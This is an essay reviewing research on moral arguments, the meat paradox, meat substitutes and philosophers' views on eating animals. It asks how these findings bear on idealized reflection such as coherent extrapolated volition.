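Two reviews commissioned by the Unjournal, a group that arranges public reviews of research, criticize the meta-analysis. Jané (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects to the exclusion of small studies and to guesswork in the effect sizes. For example, when a paper reported that a treatment had no effect but gave no figures, Green and colleagues recorded the effect as 0.01. *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025) praises the statistics but finds that the search for studies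 was not systematic. These are reasonable complaints, and a better search might change the averages a little, but it would have to find many strong trials that everyone else has missed to make leaflets look effective.

The 41 studies include Jalil's trial but neither of the philosophy trials, presumably because their comparison groups were not properly random. The strictest review therefore omits the best evidence that moral argument changes what people buy. Most of the animal-welfare appeals it does include are much shorter than a class. A leaflet takes a few minutes to read, and nobody has to answer an objection to it, so its effect is weak evidence about what an hour of argument would do.

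### Why weaker methods find larger effects

Green, Smith and Mathur also tried adding 22 studies that had narrowly failed to meet their conditions. The average effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20, which is similar to what earlier reviews had found. The largest effects came from studies that had few participants or measured the outcome immediately.

People who have just watched a film about slaughterhouses know what the experimenter hopes to hear, so they may say that they will eat less meat, or that they have, partly to give a good impression. They may also misremember what they ate. According to Prospect's *Why are we still eating so much meat?*, almost half of British consumers in one poll said they were eating less meat than a year earlier, but measured declines have been small, and the sharpest recent one was due in large part to the rising cost of living.

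Measuring too soon causes a different problem. Suppose a conference serves a vegetarian lunch unless guests ask for meat, and most guests accept it. Researchers who count only that lunch will report a large reduction in meat eating, even if some guests have steak for dinner because they had lentils for lunch. Dietary researchers often find that people compensate in this way.

Intentions are a poor measure of behaviour, even when people report them honestly. In the second Riverside trial, some students agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week, or not at all, for at least the next month. After the class, 32% of their larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 47% for everyone else. The researchers in the first trial knew of no campus restaurant that advertised humanely raised meat, so very few of these meals could have contained meat that wasn't factory-farmed.

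### Opinions that change more than lunches

In the Riverside trials, the class raised by 14 to 17 percentage points the share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, and lowered the share of purchases with meat by 7 to 9 points. On the scale that Green, Smith and Mathur use, the class changed opinion by about 0.35 and purchases by about 0.13 in the first trial. The comparison is rough, but opinion clearly moved more than purchases did.

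In the second trial, much of the fall in meat purchases seems to have come from something other than a new moral opinion. Among students who thought eating meat was unethical, 35% of larger purchases contained meat, compared with 50% among the others. If 17% of the students had moved from the second group to the first and begun to buy lunch accordingly, purchases with meat would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points, but they fell by 9. This calculation ignores students who changed their minds only slightly.

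Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways that a class on the ethics of eating meat might have changed what students ate. Some students may already have thought factory farming was wrong, and the class prompted them to make a definite plan, such as ordering the vegetarian option the next day. Others may have found ham less appealing without changing their opinions. An idealizing procedure should probably treat these students differently. The first group would be acting on a value they already had, which such a procedure is supposed to help people do. The second group would have acquired a distaste that may have nothing to do with their values and could fade within a month.

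People who have changed their minds about eating meat might go on buying it for ordinary reasons. One is price, though it can't be the whole explanation. According to Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time*, plant-based meals at the college in Jalil's trial were always available and cost the same as the others, yet most students who heard the talk still chose meat most of the time. People may also not know what to eat instead. Sciencenews.dk's *Why we cling to meat* describes a Danish questionnaire study in which people knew about vegetables but not about meals they could make from them, and were wary of unfamiliar food. People who enjoy meat also have a motive to forget an argument against it.

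Most of these obstacles would not affect an ideal procedure such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A student who sincerely thinks factory farming is wrong, but buys a chicken sandwich because she is hungry and the falafel queue is long, would presumably count as an opponent of factory farming. On this view, the 54% who disapproved after the class are a better guide to the outcome of reflection than the 42% of purchases that still contained meat.

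However, a purchase can also show how much a person cares. Someone who says factory farming is wrong but buys a meat sandwich every day, when the falafel is just as cheap and quick to buy, may think it is only a minor wrong, like arriving late. The questionnaire results give some support for this reading. After the class, at least 12% of the students in the second trial agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical but did not agree that they should feel guilty about it, and a person with weak concern for animals could easily give both answers. Willingness to give up nearly all factory-farmed meat for a month is probably a better sign of strong concern, because it involves a real sacrifice. The class raised the share of students willing to do this from 27% to 34%.

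The effect of a long reflection also can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of an hour. If one class persuades 17% of students, three more would not persuade everyone else, because the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds first. Most of these students had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism before, and 46% still did not agree with Rachels after the class. The researchers also measured opinions only once after each class, within about a week, so opinions may have faded faster than the change in purchases. All the trials that tracked purchases after a class took place in southern California, where vegetarianism is familiar and fairly respectable. A similar class elsewhere could have less effect or even backfire.

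The classes provide some evidence about the direction in which reflection changes moral views. In both trials, students became more concerned about animals, including those whose teachers ate meat and those who saw no film. If moral views drifted at random during reflection, a class on meat would be as likely to reduce students' concern as to increase it. A small effect like this could matter a great deal over a long reflection if it continued. But it came from a reading list that gave only one side of the argument, and nobody has yet run the same trial with both sides.

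## Experiments on how eating animals shapes beliefs about them

Some of the Riverside students who thought that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong went on buying it. Most people who eat meat have a milder form of this conflict, which psychologists call the meat paradox. They like animals and dislike cruelty, but they eat animals that farmers have treated badly. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* reports that meat eaters' attitudes to farm animals are less positive than other people's but still positive, so dislike of these animals does not explain the paradox.

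The usual account of how people both care about animals and eat them draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. People can end the discomfort by giving up meat. They can also avoid thinking about where meat comes from, which is easier when shops sell it without heads, hair or eyes, or come to believe that the animals felt little. If people believe that cows feel little because the belief makes eating beef more comfortable, idealized reflection that corrects their mistakes should increase their concern for cows.

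### Beef, nuts and apples

In an early test of this idea, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general, and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly lowered their ratings of the mental states a cow would need in order to suffer. Eating the beef taught people nothing about cows, so new information can't explain the difference.

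*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three further studies with Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain and memory. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). People may see less mind in animals because they eat them, or they may avoid eating animals that seem to have more mind.

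In the second study, 66 meat-eating students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. They read that one animal would spend its time grazing and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. They then rated each animal from 1 to 7 on 15 mental capacities. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08, although the pictures gave no reason to think their minds differed. A separate group of 57 vegetarians rated both at about 5.06.

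In the third study, 120 students first rated a cow or a sheep in what they believed was a separate pilot study. About 20 minutes later, they agreed to eat whatever they were given as a condition of continuing. They then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat on the table. Half expected to taste the meat and half expected an apple. While the researchers fetched plates, the students rated another animal. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting meat and hardly changed, from 4.40 to 4.38, among those expecting an apple.

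A simpler explanation is that seeing an animal as food is enough to make people think less of it, without any motive. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) found that classifying an animal as food lowers the moral standing people give it. But in the third study, all the students wrote about turning livestock into meat, and only those about to eat meat lowered their ratings. The students' emotions fit the dissonance account less well. Those who lowered their ratings more reported slightly less negative emotion, but the group expecting meat was not measurably more upset than the group expecting apples.

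### Repeating the tests

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters. The correlations were almost the same as before. The slaughter text had a somewhat smaller effect, 0.30 compared with 0.40 in the original, but it was very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not repeat the roast meat study, so the evidence on what people do when they are about to eat the animal still depends heavily on 120 Australian students.

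Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, ran two looser versions online with American meat eaters, who first chose a meat dish they might be asked to cook. In the original second study, everyone saw the grazing animal first, so boredom might have lowered their second ratings. Tan and colleagues varied the order in their first study and still found a drop. In their second study, they asked about cows or pigs in general, not the individual in the picture. Some participants saw an ordinary picture with text about slaughter, and others saw the slaughter itself.

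| Experiment | Meat eaters | Rating of the animal left in peace | Rating of the animal killed for meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, picture of slaughter | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 |

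The text-only version is the closest of Tan's tests to the original, and its drop of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The effect seems real but small, at most about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

Tan and colleagues also looked for traits that predict who lowers their ratings most. In the first study, people with high scores for openness and intellect, a personality trait that includes curiosity and tolerance of uncertainty, did not lower them at all. The second study did not confirm the result for intellect, but people who scored high on openness or were good at managing their emotions again kept their ratings steady. Idealized reflection might strengthen these qualities. However, the findings come from a search through dozens of traits, so some of them are probably due to chance.

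### Learning that pigs are clever

People can also accept a fact about an animal but give it no weight. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) first told 59 Americans about the "trablans", an invented species on another planet. Some read that trablans use tools and solve problems, and others that they do neither. When asked to vote on hunting trablans for food, 94% of the first group and 61% of the second voted against it.

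In the second study, 143 British people who ate pork read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either cleverer or less clever than dogs. They also read that people in the West eat pigs, people in Asia and South America eat tapirs, and settlers on another planet eat trablans. Then they answered five questions, such as how guilty they would feel about eating the animal, on scales from 0 to 100. In the third study, with 117 people, some gave their own view of pigs. Others guessed the view of "John", who has a pet dog, loves bacon and has just read about how intelligent pigs are.

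| Whose view, and of which animal | Animal described as less clever | Animal described as clever |
|---|---|---|
| Own view of trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 |
| Own view of tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 |
| Own view of pigs, second study | 43.7 | 52.7 |
| Own view of pigs, third study | 33.5 | 42.9 |
| John's view of pigs, third study | 29.3 | 59.6 |

Piazza and Loughnan's results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that an animal's intelligence matters to people unless they eat that animal themselves. Hearing that pigs were clever raised concern for them by about nine points in both studies. Neither rise was statistically significant, but small samples can miss a real effect of that size. In the second study, the differences between the increases for pigs and the other two animals were also within the range of chance, so the study did not show that the information mattered less for pigs.

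The comparison with John was statistically significant. Piazza and Loughnan found the same result when they combined two earlier data sets with 168 people, and Riley (2021) reproduced it in *The Influence of Beliefs About Animal Agency on Moral Judgments*. Kozachenko and Piazza (2024), in *How bad is it to eat an intelligent chicken?*, found the same pattern among adults judging hamburgers. The result may still reflect how people imagine John more than how they deceive themselves. Leaflets and films about farm animals have had little effect on what people eat, so participants may have correctly predicted that the information would hardly move them but mistakenly expected it to move John.

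Ignoring a pig's intelligence is not in itself a mistake. Singer thinks pain counts equally in intelligent and unintelligent animals, and Riley found that people's beliefs about pigs' intelligence only weakly predicted how much they thought pigs suffer. The mistake would be to treat intelligence as a reason to spare tapirs but not pigs. More information would not correct this, since the participants already had the information. They would have to notice that they were applying two standards.

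### Natural, normal, necessary and nice

People also defend eating meat with reasons unrelated to animals' minds. The psychologist Melanie Joy identified three common ones: that meat is natural, normal and necessary. Piazza and colleagues later added a fourth, that it is nice, according to *What's cooking?*, a study of recipe videos.

Psychologists often treat the claims that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice as rationalizations, partly because people who are more committed to eating meat endorse them more. But people who believe a food is healthy and delicious will naturally eat more of it, so the correlation doesn't show that the reasons are insincere. Reflection would probably affect each reason differently. "Necessary" is a claim about health that full information could settle, and many dietitians think that healthy adults can do well without meat. "Normal" describes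 what other people do now, which reflection might change. "Natural" is true in that humans have long eaten meat, but people have been glad to give up many other practices with a long history. "Nice" would remain true for anyone who still enjoyed the taste, but they would still have to decide how much suffering that pleasure justifies.

### Children and adults

If eating animals teaches people to think less of them, children should think more of them than adults do. In a 2021 experiment by Matti Wilks and colleagues, most children aged five to nine chose to save ten dogs from a sinking boat over one human, while most adults chose to save one human over a hundred dogs. *Becoming Speciesist*, a later study of the same question, notes that the children and adults had similar views about how intelligent and sentient humans and animals are.

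McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, compared 119 English children with 181 young adults aged 18 to 21 and 179 adults aged 29 to 59. Most of the children were about ten years old, and most ate meat. Participants rated how well humans should treat various beings on a scale from 1 to 5. The children gave pigs 4.49 and humans 4.47, while the older adults gave pigs 4.17 and humans 4.58. The young adults gave pigs only 3.97, so concern does not simply fall with age. Participants also sorted pictures into food, pets and objects. Among those who classed a farm animal as either food or a pet, 49% of the children and 20% of the older adults called it a pet.

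McGuire and his colleagues think these differences suggest that people learn their view of animals from society. In a University of Exeter press release about a related study, McGuire suggests that teenagers learn how the food system works and then turn to ideas about human superiority and survival to ease their discomfort. On this reading, adults have acquired a bias that protects their diet, and reflection should weaken it. *Values Over Virtues* (2025) proposes, less cynically, that children learn to eat some animals by seeing how much food matters in their culture.

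Adults might also have learned a distinction that is justified. A seven-year-old knows little about what a human life involves or how a death affects a family. Children's judgements aren't obviously a better guide in other respects either. In one study cited in *Becoming Speciesist*, most children thought that violence against an animal was worse than hurting another child, and few adults would expect to return to that view after long reflection. Kozachenko and Piazza found that adults seemed to discount a farm animal's intelligence selfishly, but children did not. According to Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age*, this was because children gave no weight to intelligence in either chickens or kākāpōs, a parrot from New Zealand.

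*Becoming Speciesist* reports an experiment on whether adults have learned to favor humans over animals. Children aged six to ten and adults in the United States heard a story in which magical snow made some people and some monkeys very smart and others much less smart, though all of them could feel emotions and pain equally. They then chose whom to save from sinking boats. Children put humans first less often than adults did, even when the monkey was as smart as the person or smarter, and a second experiment in Spain found the same difference. So adults' stronger preference for humans doesn't come only from valuing intelligence more. It could still be a loyalty to humans like the one Bernard Williams defended, which doesn't depend on their abilities.

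All these studies compare people of different ages at one time. Today's children may grow into adults who care more about animals than today's adults do.

### How much self-interest takes away

If self-interest lowers people's concern for the animals they eat, removing it should raise their concern by the same amount. The experiments measure how much a snack or a caption changes the concern of people who have already eaten meat for years. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated conflict over a lifetime may change how people see farm animals, until eating them hardly bothers anyone. In that case, most of the distortion was present before the experiments began, and they would not measure it.

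In Bastian's second study, meat eaters and vegetarians differed by 0.76 points in their ratings of the grazing animal's mind, more than three times the effect of the slaughter text. This gap may overstate how much eating meat changes beliefs, because people who see rich minds in cows are more likely to become vegetarians, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that vegetarians may have a motive to exaggerate animals' minds. Someone who rates a cow's mind more highly also need not give the cow more moral weight.

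The British participants gave clever tapirs a score of 78 and equally clever pigs 53. They seem to have had something to lose only in the case of pigs, since they could express guilt about eating tapirs without giving up anything they eat. Self-interest can make people too harsh, but people can also be too generous when someone else would have to make the sacrifice. The tapir score may therefore be no closer than the pig score to what participants would think after reflection.

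An idealizing procedure might not remove self-interest. Firth's ideal observer has no personal stake, but coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from people who do. Under CEV, a meat eater would learn how her appetite had affected her beliefs, which is the factual part of a debunking argument, and she could then correct the beliefs and keep the appetite. If she had other food she liked just as much, her motive to think badly of cows might disappear without any reflection.

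Much of the priority people give to humans also seems unrelated to eating animals. Americans seldom eat monkeys or chimpanzees, but most adults would save a human over a chimpanzee with the same abilities. The habit of discounting pigs may spread to other animals, but nobody has shown that it does. A meat eater who lost all interest in meat might believe that cows feel much more and still always save a human over a cow. None of the experiments tested whether she would also want to close the farms, a choice in which humans would lose much less than a life.

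## Whether cheap substitutes for animal products make concern easier

If an appetite for beef lowers people's regard for cows, good beef made without cows should raise it. This is one version of a broader hypothesis that many people resist arguments about animals because accepting them would mean giving up food they like or a business they own, and that they would accept the same arguments if the sacrifice were small. If so, a rich society with cheap substitutes might treat animals far better than ours does, even if its members had thought no harder about ethics than we have.

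Cheap substitutes could help animals in several ways. People who no longer eat pork have no motive to tell themselves that pigs feel little. People might also switch to save money and only later come to find slaughterhouses disturbing. Governments might be more willing to close the remaining farms, since fewer people would lose their jobs. That could end factory farming even if everyone's opinion of pigs stayed the same.

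### A model of convenient beliefs

The economists Nina Hestermann, Yves Le Yaouanq and Nicolas Treich modelled the idea that people believe what suits their diet, and Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, added a substitute for meat. In the model, a person learns how much harm farming does and decides how much of it to admit to herself. Later she chooses how much meat to buy, and feels guilt in proportion to both the meat she eats and the harm she believes in. Admitting a little more harm, ε, helps her choose well but makes her feel worse, and the discomfort costs her

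(1 − k) × ω × c × ε

where c is the amount of meat she expects to eat, ω is how strongly she feels guilt, and k is the weight she gives to choosing well rather than feeling comfortable.

Someone who expects to eat meat ten times a week therefore loses twice as much by being honest with herself as someone who expects to eat it five times, and a vegetarian loses nothing. A substitute that people want reduces how much meat they expect to eat, so it should make them more willing to believe that farms cause suffering, while one that nobody wants should not affect beliefs.

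### Reading about meat without animals

Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt tested this on 6,000 American adults. Some read about an ordinary meatball, some about a plant-based one, and most about one made of cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughter. Half of those who read about cultivated meat also saw comments from earlier participants, who called it "disgusting" and "unnatural". Almost everyone then watched a 90-second undercover video from a large pig farm.

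The table compares reading about cultivated meat with reading about ordinary meat, and shows the added effect of the hostile comments. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would not easily explain.

| Measure | Effect of reading about cultivated meat | Further effect of hostile comments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that vegetarian food is morally better (1 to 5) | −0.24* | −0.04 |
| Belief that meat production harms animals (rating) | −0.06 | −0.06* |
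| Donation to a farm-animal charity, out of $20 | −$0.55 | −$0.01 |
| Amount people would pay to avoid the video | −$0.16 | −$0.51* |
| Value of ordinary meat relative to plant-based meat | +12% | +12%* |

Learning about cultivated meat made people less inclined to see vegetarian food as morally better. This does not fit the model, in which an unwanted product should have no effect. Nearly 40% of those who read about cultivated meat had no interest in it at all, though most said they would eat it. The researchers suspect a backlash, in which people saw the news as a threat to their usual meat and defended that meat. Plant-based meat had no clear effect, perhaps because people know that veggie burgers have not replaced beef. Most of the effects on beliefs lasted at least a month, and two more experiments with 5,175 online workers gave similar results.

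Freitas-Groff and colleagues also conclude that people who view cultivated meat favourably become more concerned about animals, as the model predicts, but the evidence for this is thinner. The hostile comments made people like cultivated meat less and made them slightly less likely to believe that farming harms animals, but had no detectable effect on moral preference or donations. The comments could also have affected the belief about farming directly, by making ordinary meat seem natural in comparison. The researchers estimated that, for someone who liked cultivated meat, the news would raise agreement that vegetarian food is morally better by 0.18 points, with a margin of error about five times as large.

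One experiment did find what the model predicts. Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich told French students about a new substitute for foie gras, and the students then made fewer arguments in favour of meat. But foie gras is a luxury that many people already feel uneasy about, so it is much easier to give up than meatballs.

In *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020), 1,502 American adults each read one of four short articles. Those who read about cultivated meat, or about plant-based products that closely imitate meat, scored 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale of opposition to animal farming, which included support for banning slaughterhouses. An article about simpler plant-based food had no effect on opposition. None of the articles changed participants' speciesism or how much mind they attributed to animals. People may have concluded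 that technology would solve the problem and that bans were unnecessary.

These experiments tested reactions to news about products that most participants had never tasted. No published experiment appears to have supplied people with a cheap substitute they liked, let them eat it for several months, and then asked how much animals matter. The existing results count against the idea that the mere prospect of a substitute makes people care more about animals, but they don't refute the cost hypothesis.

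### People who cut down on meat

If eating less meat leaves people with less to justify, a month without it should soften their views. Piazza, Gregson and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring a meat-free pledge with smartphones*, assigned 325 people in Britain, Germany and Australia either to try 28 days without meat or to eat as usual. Participants reported their meals every day and photographed the main one. The pledgers ate less meat during the month but craved it more, and a month later they were eating about as much as before.

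Their attitudes changed no more than those of the comparison group. By the end, both groups' agreement that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice had fallen by about one point on a scale from 16 to 112, perhaps because everyone had received recipes and reasons to avoid meat. This is the best-designed trial of whether eating less meat changes people's views, but it did not measure views on the treatment of farmed animals, which matter most here. The researchers had planned to ask about them but left those questions out by mistake.

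Becker, Kozmér and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance*, followed 40 people who had chosen to take part in Veganuary, a campaign to eat vegan food for January. Only 11 avoided meat completely. The more people cut down, the more their disgust at pictures of cooked meat tended to increase (the correlation between change in meat eaten and change in disgust was −0.44). Natalia Lawrence, one of the researchers, suggested in a statement published by Veganuary (2024) that people who stop eating meat may no longer need to suppress their negative feelings about it.

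That would fit the model, but the study can't show it. There was no comparison group, the participants already wanted to change, and some may have become disgusted for another reason and cut down as a result. Disgust at bacon is also different from concern for pigs. Becker and colleagues suggest that humans may have evolved to find all meat disgusting by default, because it can carry disease, and learn to suppress the feeling for the meats they eat. If so, people could lose their taste for pork without becoming more concerned about pigs.

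Another study, which Faunalytics summarises in *Leveraging Cognitive Dissonance To Reduce Meat Consumption*, found that frequent meat eaters who cared about animals tended to avoid information about animal welfare, while occasional meat eaters were more likely to look it up. This fits the idea that eating less meat makes it easier to be honest about how animals are treated. But the occasional meat eaters may have been more curious about animals to begin with.

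### Price, naturalness and the law

A lower price can't change people's diets if they don't want the cheaper food. In a 2020 study of hypothetical purchases, Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk asked Americans to choose between farm-raised beef, two plant-based versions and a cultivated one. With prices equal, 72% of those who bought anything would have chosen the farm-raised beef and 5% the cultivated meat. Farm-raised beef kept a majority even when the researchers halved the price of the alternatives. Peacock (2023), in a report for Rethink Priorities, concluded that plant-based meat would not currently replace animal meat even if the two were equal in price, taste and convenience.

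People's current views of meat substitutes may change as they get used to the food. Fesenfeld, Zeiske and colleagues, in *Tasting and labeling meat substitute products can affect consumers’ product evaluations*, found that people who tasted meat substitutes rated their taste and texture more highly. Tasting did not directly make them want the products more or think them better for animals, though those who came to like the taste did want them more. This gives some support to the idea that behaviour can change before moral concern does, but tasting does not seem to have made participants think more about animals.

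People also object to some technologies that would reduce suffering. *Public attitudes toward the use of technology* reports a survey of 747 people, more than half of them Canadian, who each judged one of three proposals on a scale from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (very right). Laboratory-grown meat averaged 3.7, farm animals engineered to feel nothing 2.6, and blind chickens 2.5. An animal that feels nothing can't suffer, so many respondents must have cared about something else, such as naturalness or respect for the animal. Someone who thinks this way might reject laboratory-grown meat and sincerely believe she is defending a proper relationship with animals.

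Governments have acted on similar feelings. Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in 2023. Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, and in 2025 Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas passed bans or moratoriums. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented his state's ban as a way to protect ranchers from a global elite. Hardly any shops sold cultivated meat when these laws passed, so it had not yet taken business from anyone. Producers and their allies can evidently organise against a substitute well before it becomes cheap, which makes it harder for the price to fall.

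Legislators could still turn against animal farming once the industry had shrunk. When Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, only about a dozen fur farms were left, and few people had an interest in defending them. But the law let shops keep selling imported fur. The ban is therefore better evidence of how easily a country can abolish a small industry than of how much its people had come to care about mink.

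### Surplus and moral progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a more general reason to expect richer and safer societies to be kinder. They argue that humans evolved a flexible psychology that responds to conditions, not a fixed tendency to favour their own group, much as some water fleas grow spines only when they detect predators. Where people face infectious disease, violent competition with other groups and scarcity, they develop a suspicious morality that excludes outsiders. Where institutions and technology have reduced these threats, people can develop a more inclusive morality, which Buchanan and Powell compare to a luxury good. They count the growing recognition that some animals matter morally as one of the great examples of moral progress.

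Some survey evidence fits Buchanan and Powell's theory. According to Forethought, the World Values Survey finds that people in industrialising societies move from values centred on survival toward values centred on self-expression. But the theory explains hostility better than it explains farming. People may fear a foreign tribe because it could attack them or bring disease, and they may stop fearing it when they feel safe. Farmers keep hens in cages to make eggs cheaper, not because they fear hens, and consumers can want cheap eggs however safe they are. Buchanan and Powell also think security makes moral progress possible but isn't its only cause, so people would still need arguments and campaigns.

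Freitas-Groff and colleagues connect moral change with particular technologies. They point out that Western attitudes to child labour changed as machines replaced children's work, and they mention whale oil as a product that fossil fuels made unnecessary. But after kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth, when they had faster ships and manufacturers had learned to turn the oil into margarine. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium only in 1982, after most of the old whaling countries had given up the trade. By then substitutes were plentiful, but whales had also become scarce, so it is hard to say how much the substitutes contributed.

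### Why wealth has not helped so far

The strongest evidence against expecting a rich future to be kind to animals is that the world has become much richer and kills far more of them. World meat production rose from about 70 million tonnes in 1961 to around 350 million in recent years, nearly doubling the amount per person. Under the model of convenient beliefs, we should expect this to make people less concerned about animals, because wealth raises c, the amount of meat a person expects to eat, long before it gives her a substitute. She then has more reason to avoid admitting that animals suffer.

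Technology lowers the price of animal products too. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* warns that automated monitoring of farm animals will make meat cheaper to produce, so more people will be able to afford it. Eating more meat may then further reduce their concern for animals, as it did in the experiment with dried beef and nuts. The cost hypothesis is therefore about the price of substitutes relative to meat, which general wealth does not reliably indicate.

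More wealth may have a different effect once people have all the meat they want. According to *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research in developed countries, people with higher incomes and more education eat less meat and buy more products from better-treated animals. An extra dollar for eggs matters little to them. But this comparison can't separate the effect of income from the effects of education or city life, and buying better eggs is a sign of weak concern at most.

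### Whether cheap concern is the result of reflection

Suppose substitutes became so good that nearly everyone supported closing animal farms. Some of these people might have come to see that their appetite had distorted their view of pigs, like a judge who sells her shares in a company and then finds the evidence against it more convincing. Idealized reflection is partly meant to remove biases of this kind, and it hardly matters whether people lost the bias by thinking or by getting a good substitute for meat.

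Others might support closing the farms only because they no longer had to give anything up. The hens would be just as well off, at least for a while, even without strong concern from these people. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* raises the possibility that if people ate a lot of cultivated meat without thinking about the ethics, fewer animals would suffer, but people would remain as insensitive to them as before.

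If substitutes replaced pork and people then found a new use for pigs, their treatment of the pigs could show whether their concern for animals was strong or had merely been easy to hold. Surgeons have begun to transplant kidneys from genetically modified pigs into people, and many patients die waiting for a human kidney. Someone with strong concern for animals could accept raising pigs for this purpose because it could save human lives, but would object to keeping them in crates to make each kidney slightly cheaper. Someone who had cared about animals only because it required little sacrifice would probably find a reason to accept the crates.

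Even shallow concern might last if people's habits changed with it. Children who grew up without slaughterhouses might find the idea of reopening them horrible, much as most people today would be horrified by sending children back to the mines. But contempt for farm animals could also persist after animal farming ends. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors farmed with the plough, which favoured men's work in the fields, hold less equal views about women today, which suggests that attitudes can outlast the technology that shaped them.

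The timing could therefore matter a good deal to a procedure such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which starts from the people alive when it begins. If cheap substitutes had already been normal for fifty years, those people would have little stake in animal farming. Wild animals would not benefit in the same way, because a good substitute for chicken makes it easier to care about hens but no easier to help a starving deer.

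## What philosophers and citizens conclude after deliberation

Most participants in the experiments on meat and its substitutes spent a few minutes or an hour on the subject. Some people have thought about it for much longer, though meat was still cheap and nearly everyone around them ate it. Philosophers can spend a career on ethics, and members of citizens' assemblies, whom organisers choose by lot, may spend months hearing experts and arguing with one another. Both groups come closer to idealized reflection than a student who has read ten pages by Rachels, but both are still far from it.

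### What philosophers say about eating animals

In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 fellow philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 (about 23%) completed it. One question was whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of the 1,764 who responded to that question.

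| Answer | Share who accepted or leaned toward only this answer |
|---|---|
| Eating meat and other animal products is permissible | 47.1% |
| Eating meat is wrong, but other animal products are permissible | 23.9% |
| Eating any animal product is wrong | 16.5% |
| Other, including more than one of the above | 12.5% |

About 40% of the philosophers surveyed thought that eating meat is ordinarily wrong, or about 45% counting those who gave more than one answer. Only about one in twenty Americans is a vegetarian, though many others may disapprove of eating meat and do it anyway.

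The survey question did not cover factory farming, so a philosopher who thinks it is fine to eat a hen that lived well but monstrous to cage one would have to choose the first answer. Some of the 47% who chose it may want to close the farms that produce most of the world's chicken, so the survey probably understates how many philosophers have strong concern for animals.

Disagreement about animals' minds does not seem to explain the split. Of the 1,092 philosophers who answered a question about consciousness, 89% said cats are conscious, 84% said newborn babies are, 65% said fish are and 35% said flies are. Philosophers who think cats are conscious presumably think cows are too, so few can be defending beef on the ground that cows feel nothing. They disagree much more about the standing of nature. Of the 890 who answered a question about environmental ethics, 42% favoured an anthropocentric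 view and 51% a non-anthropocentric one.

Philosophers are about evenly divided over eating meat, even though they have read many of the same books. If careful thought reliably led people to one answer about animals, we might expect more agreement by now. But few of these philosophers work on animals, and a specialist in another area, such as logic, may have thought about animals no more than most people have.

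### What ethics professors say and what they eat

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 American ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and later in the questionnaire reported what they had eaten.

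| Answer | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported never eating mammals | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Average number of meals with such meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Had eaten such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other departments to condemn eating mammals, but only twice as likely to avoid it completely. When asked about their last evening meal, they were no less likely than other philosophers to report eating mammal meat, and the differences between the three groups were barely larger than chance would produce. Among the ethicists who rated eating mammals as bad, 27% had eaten mammal meat the evening before.

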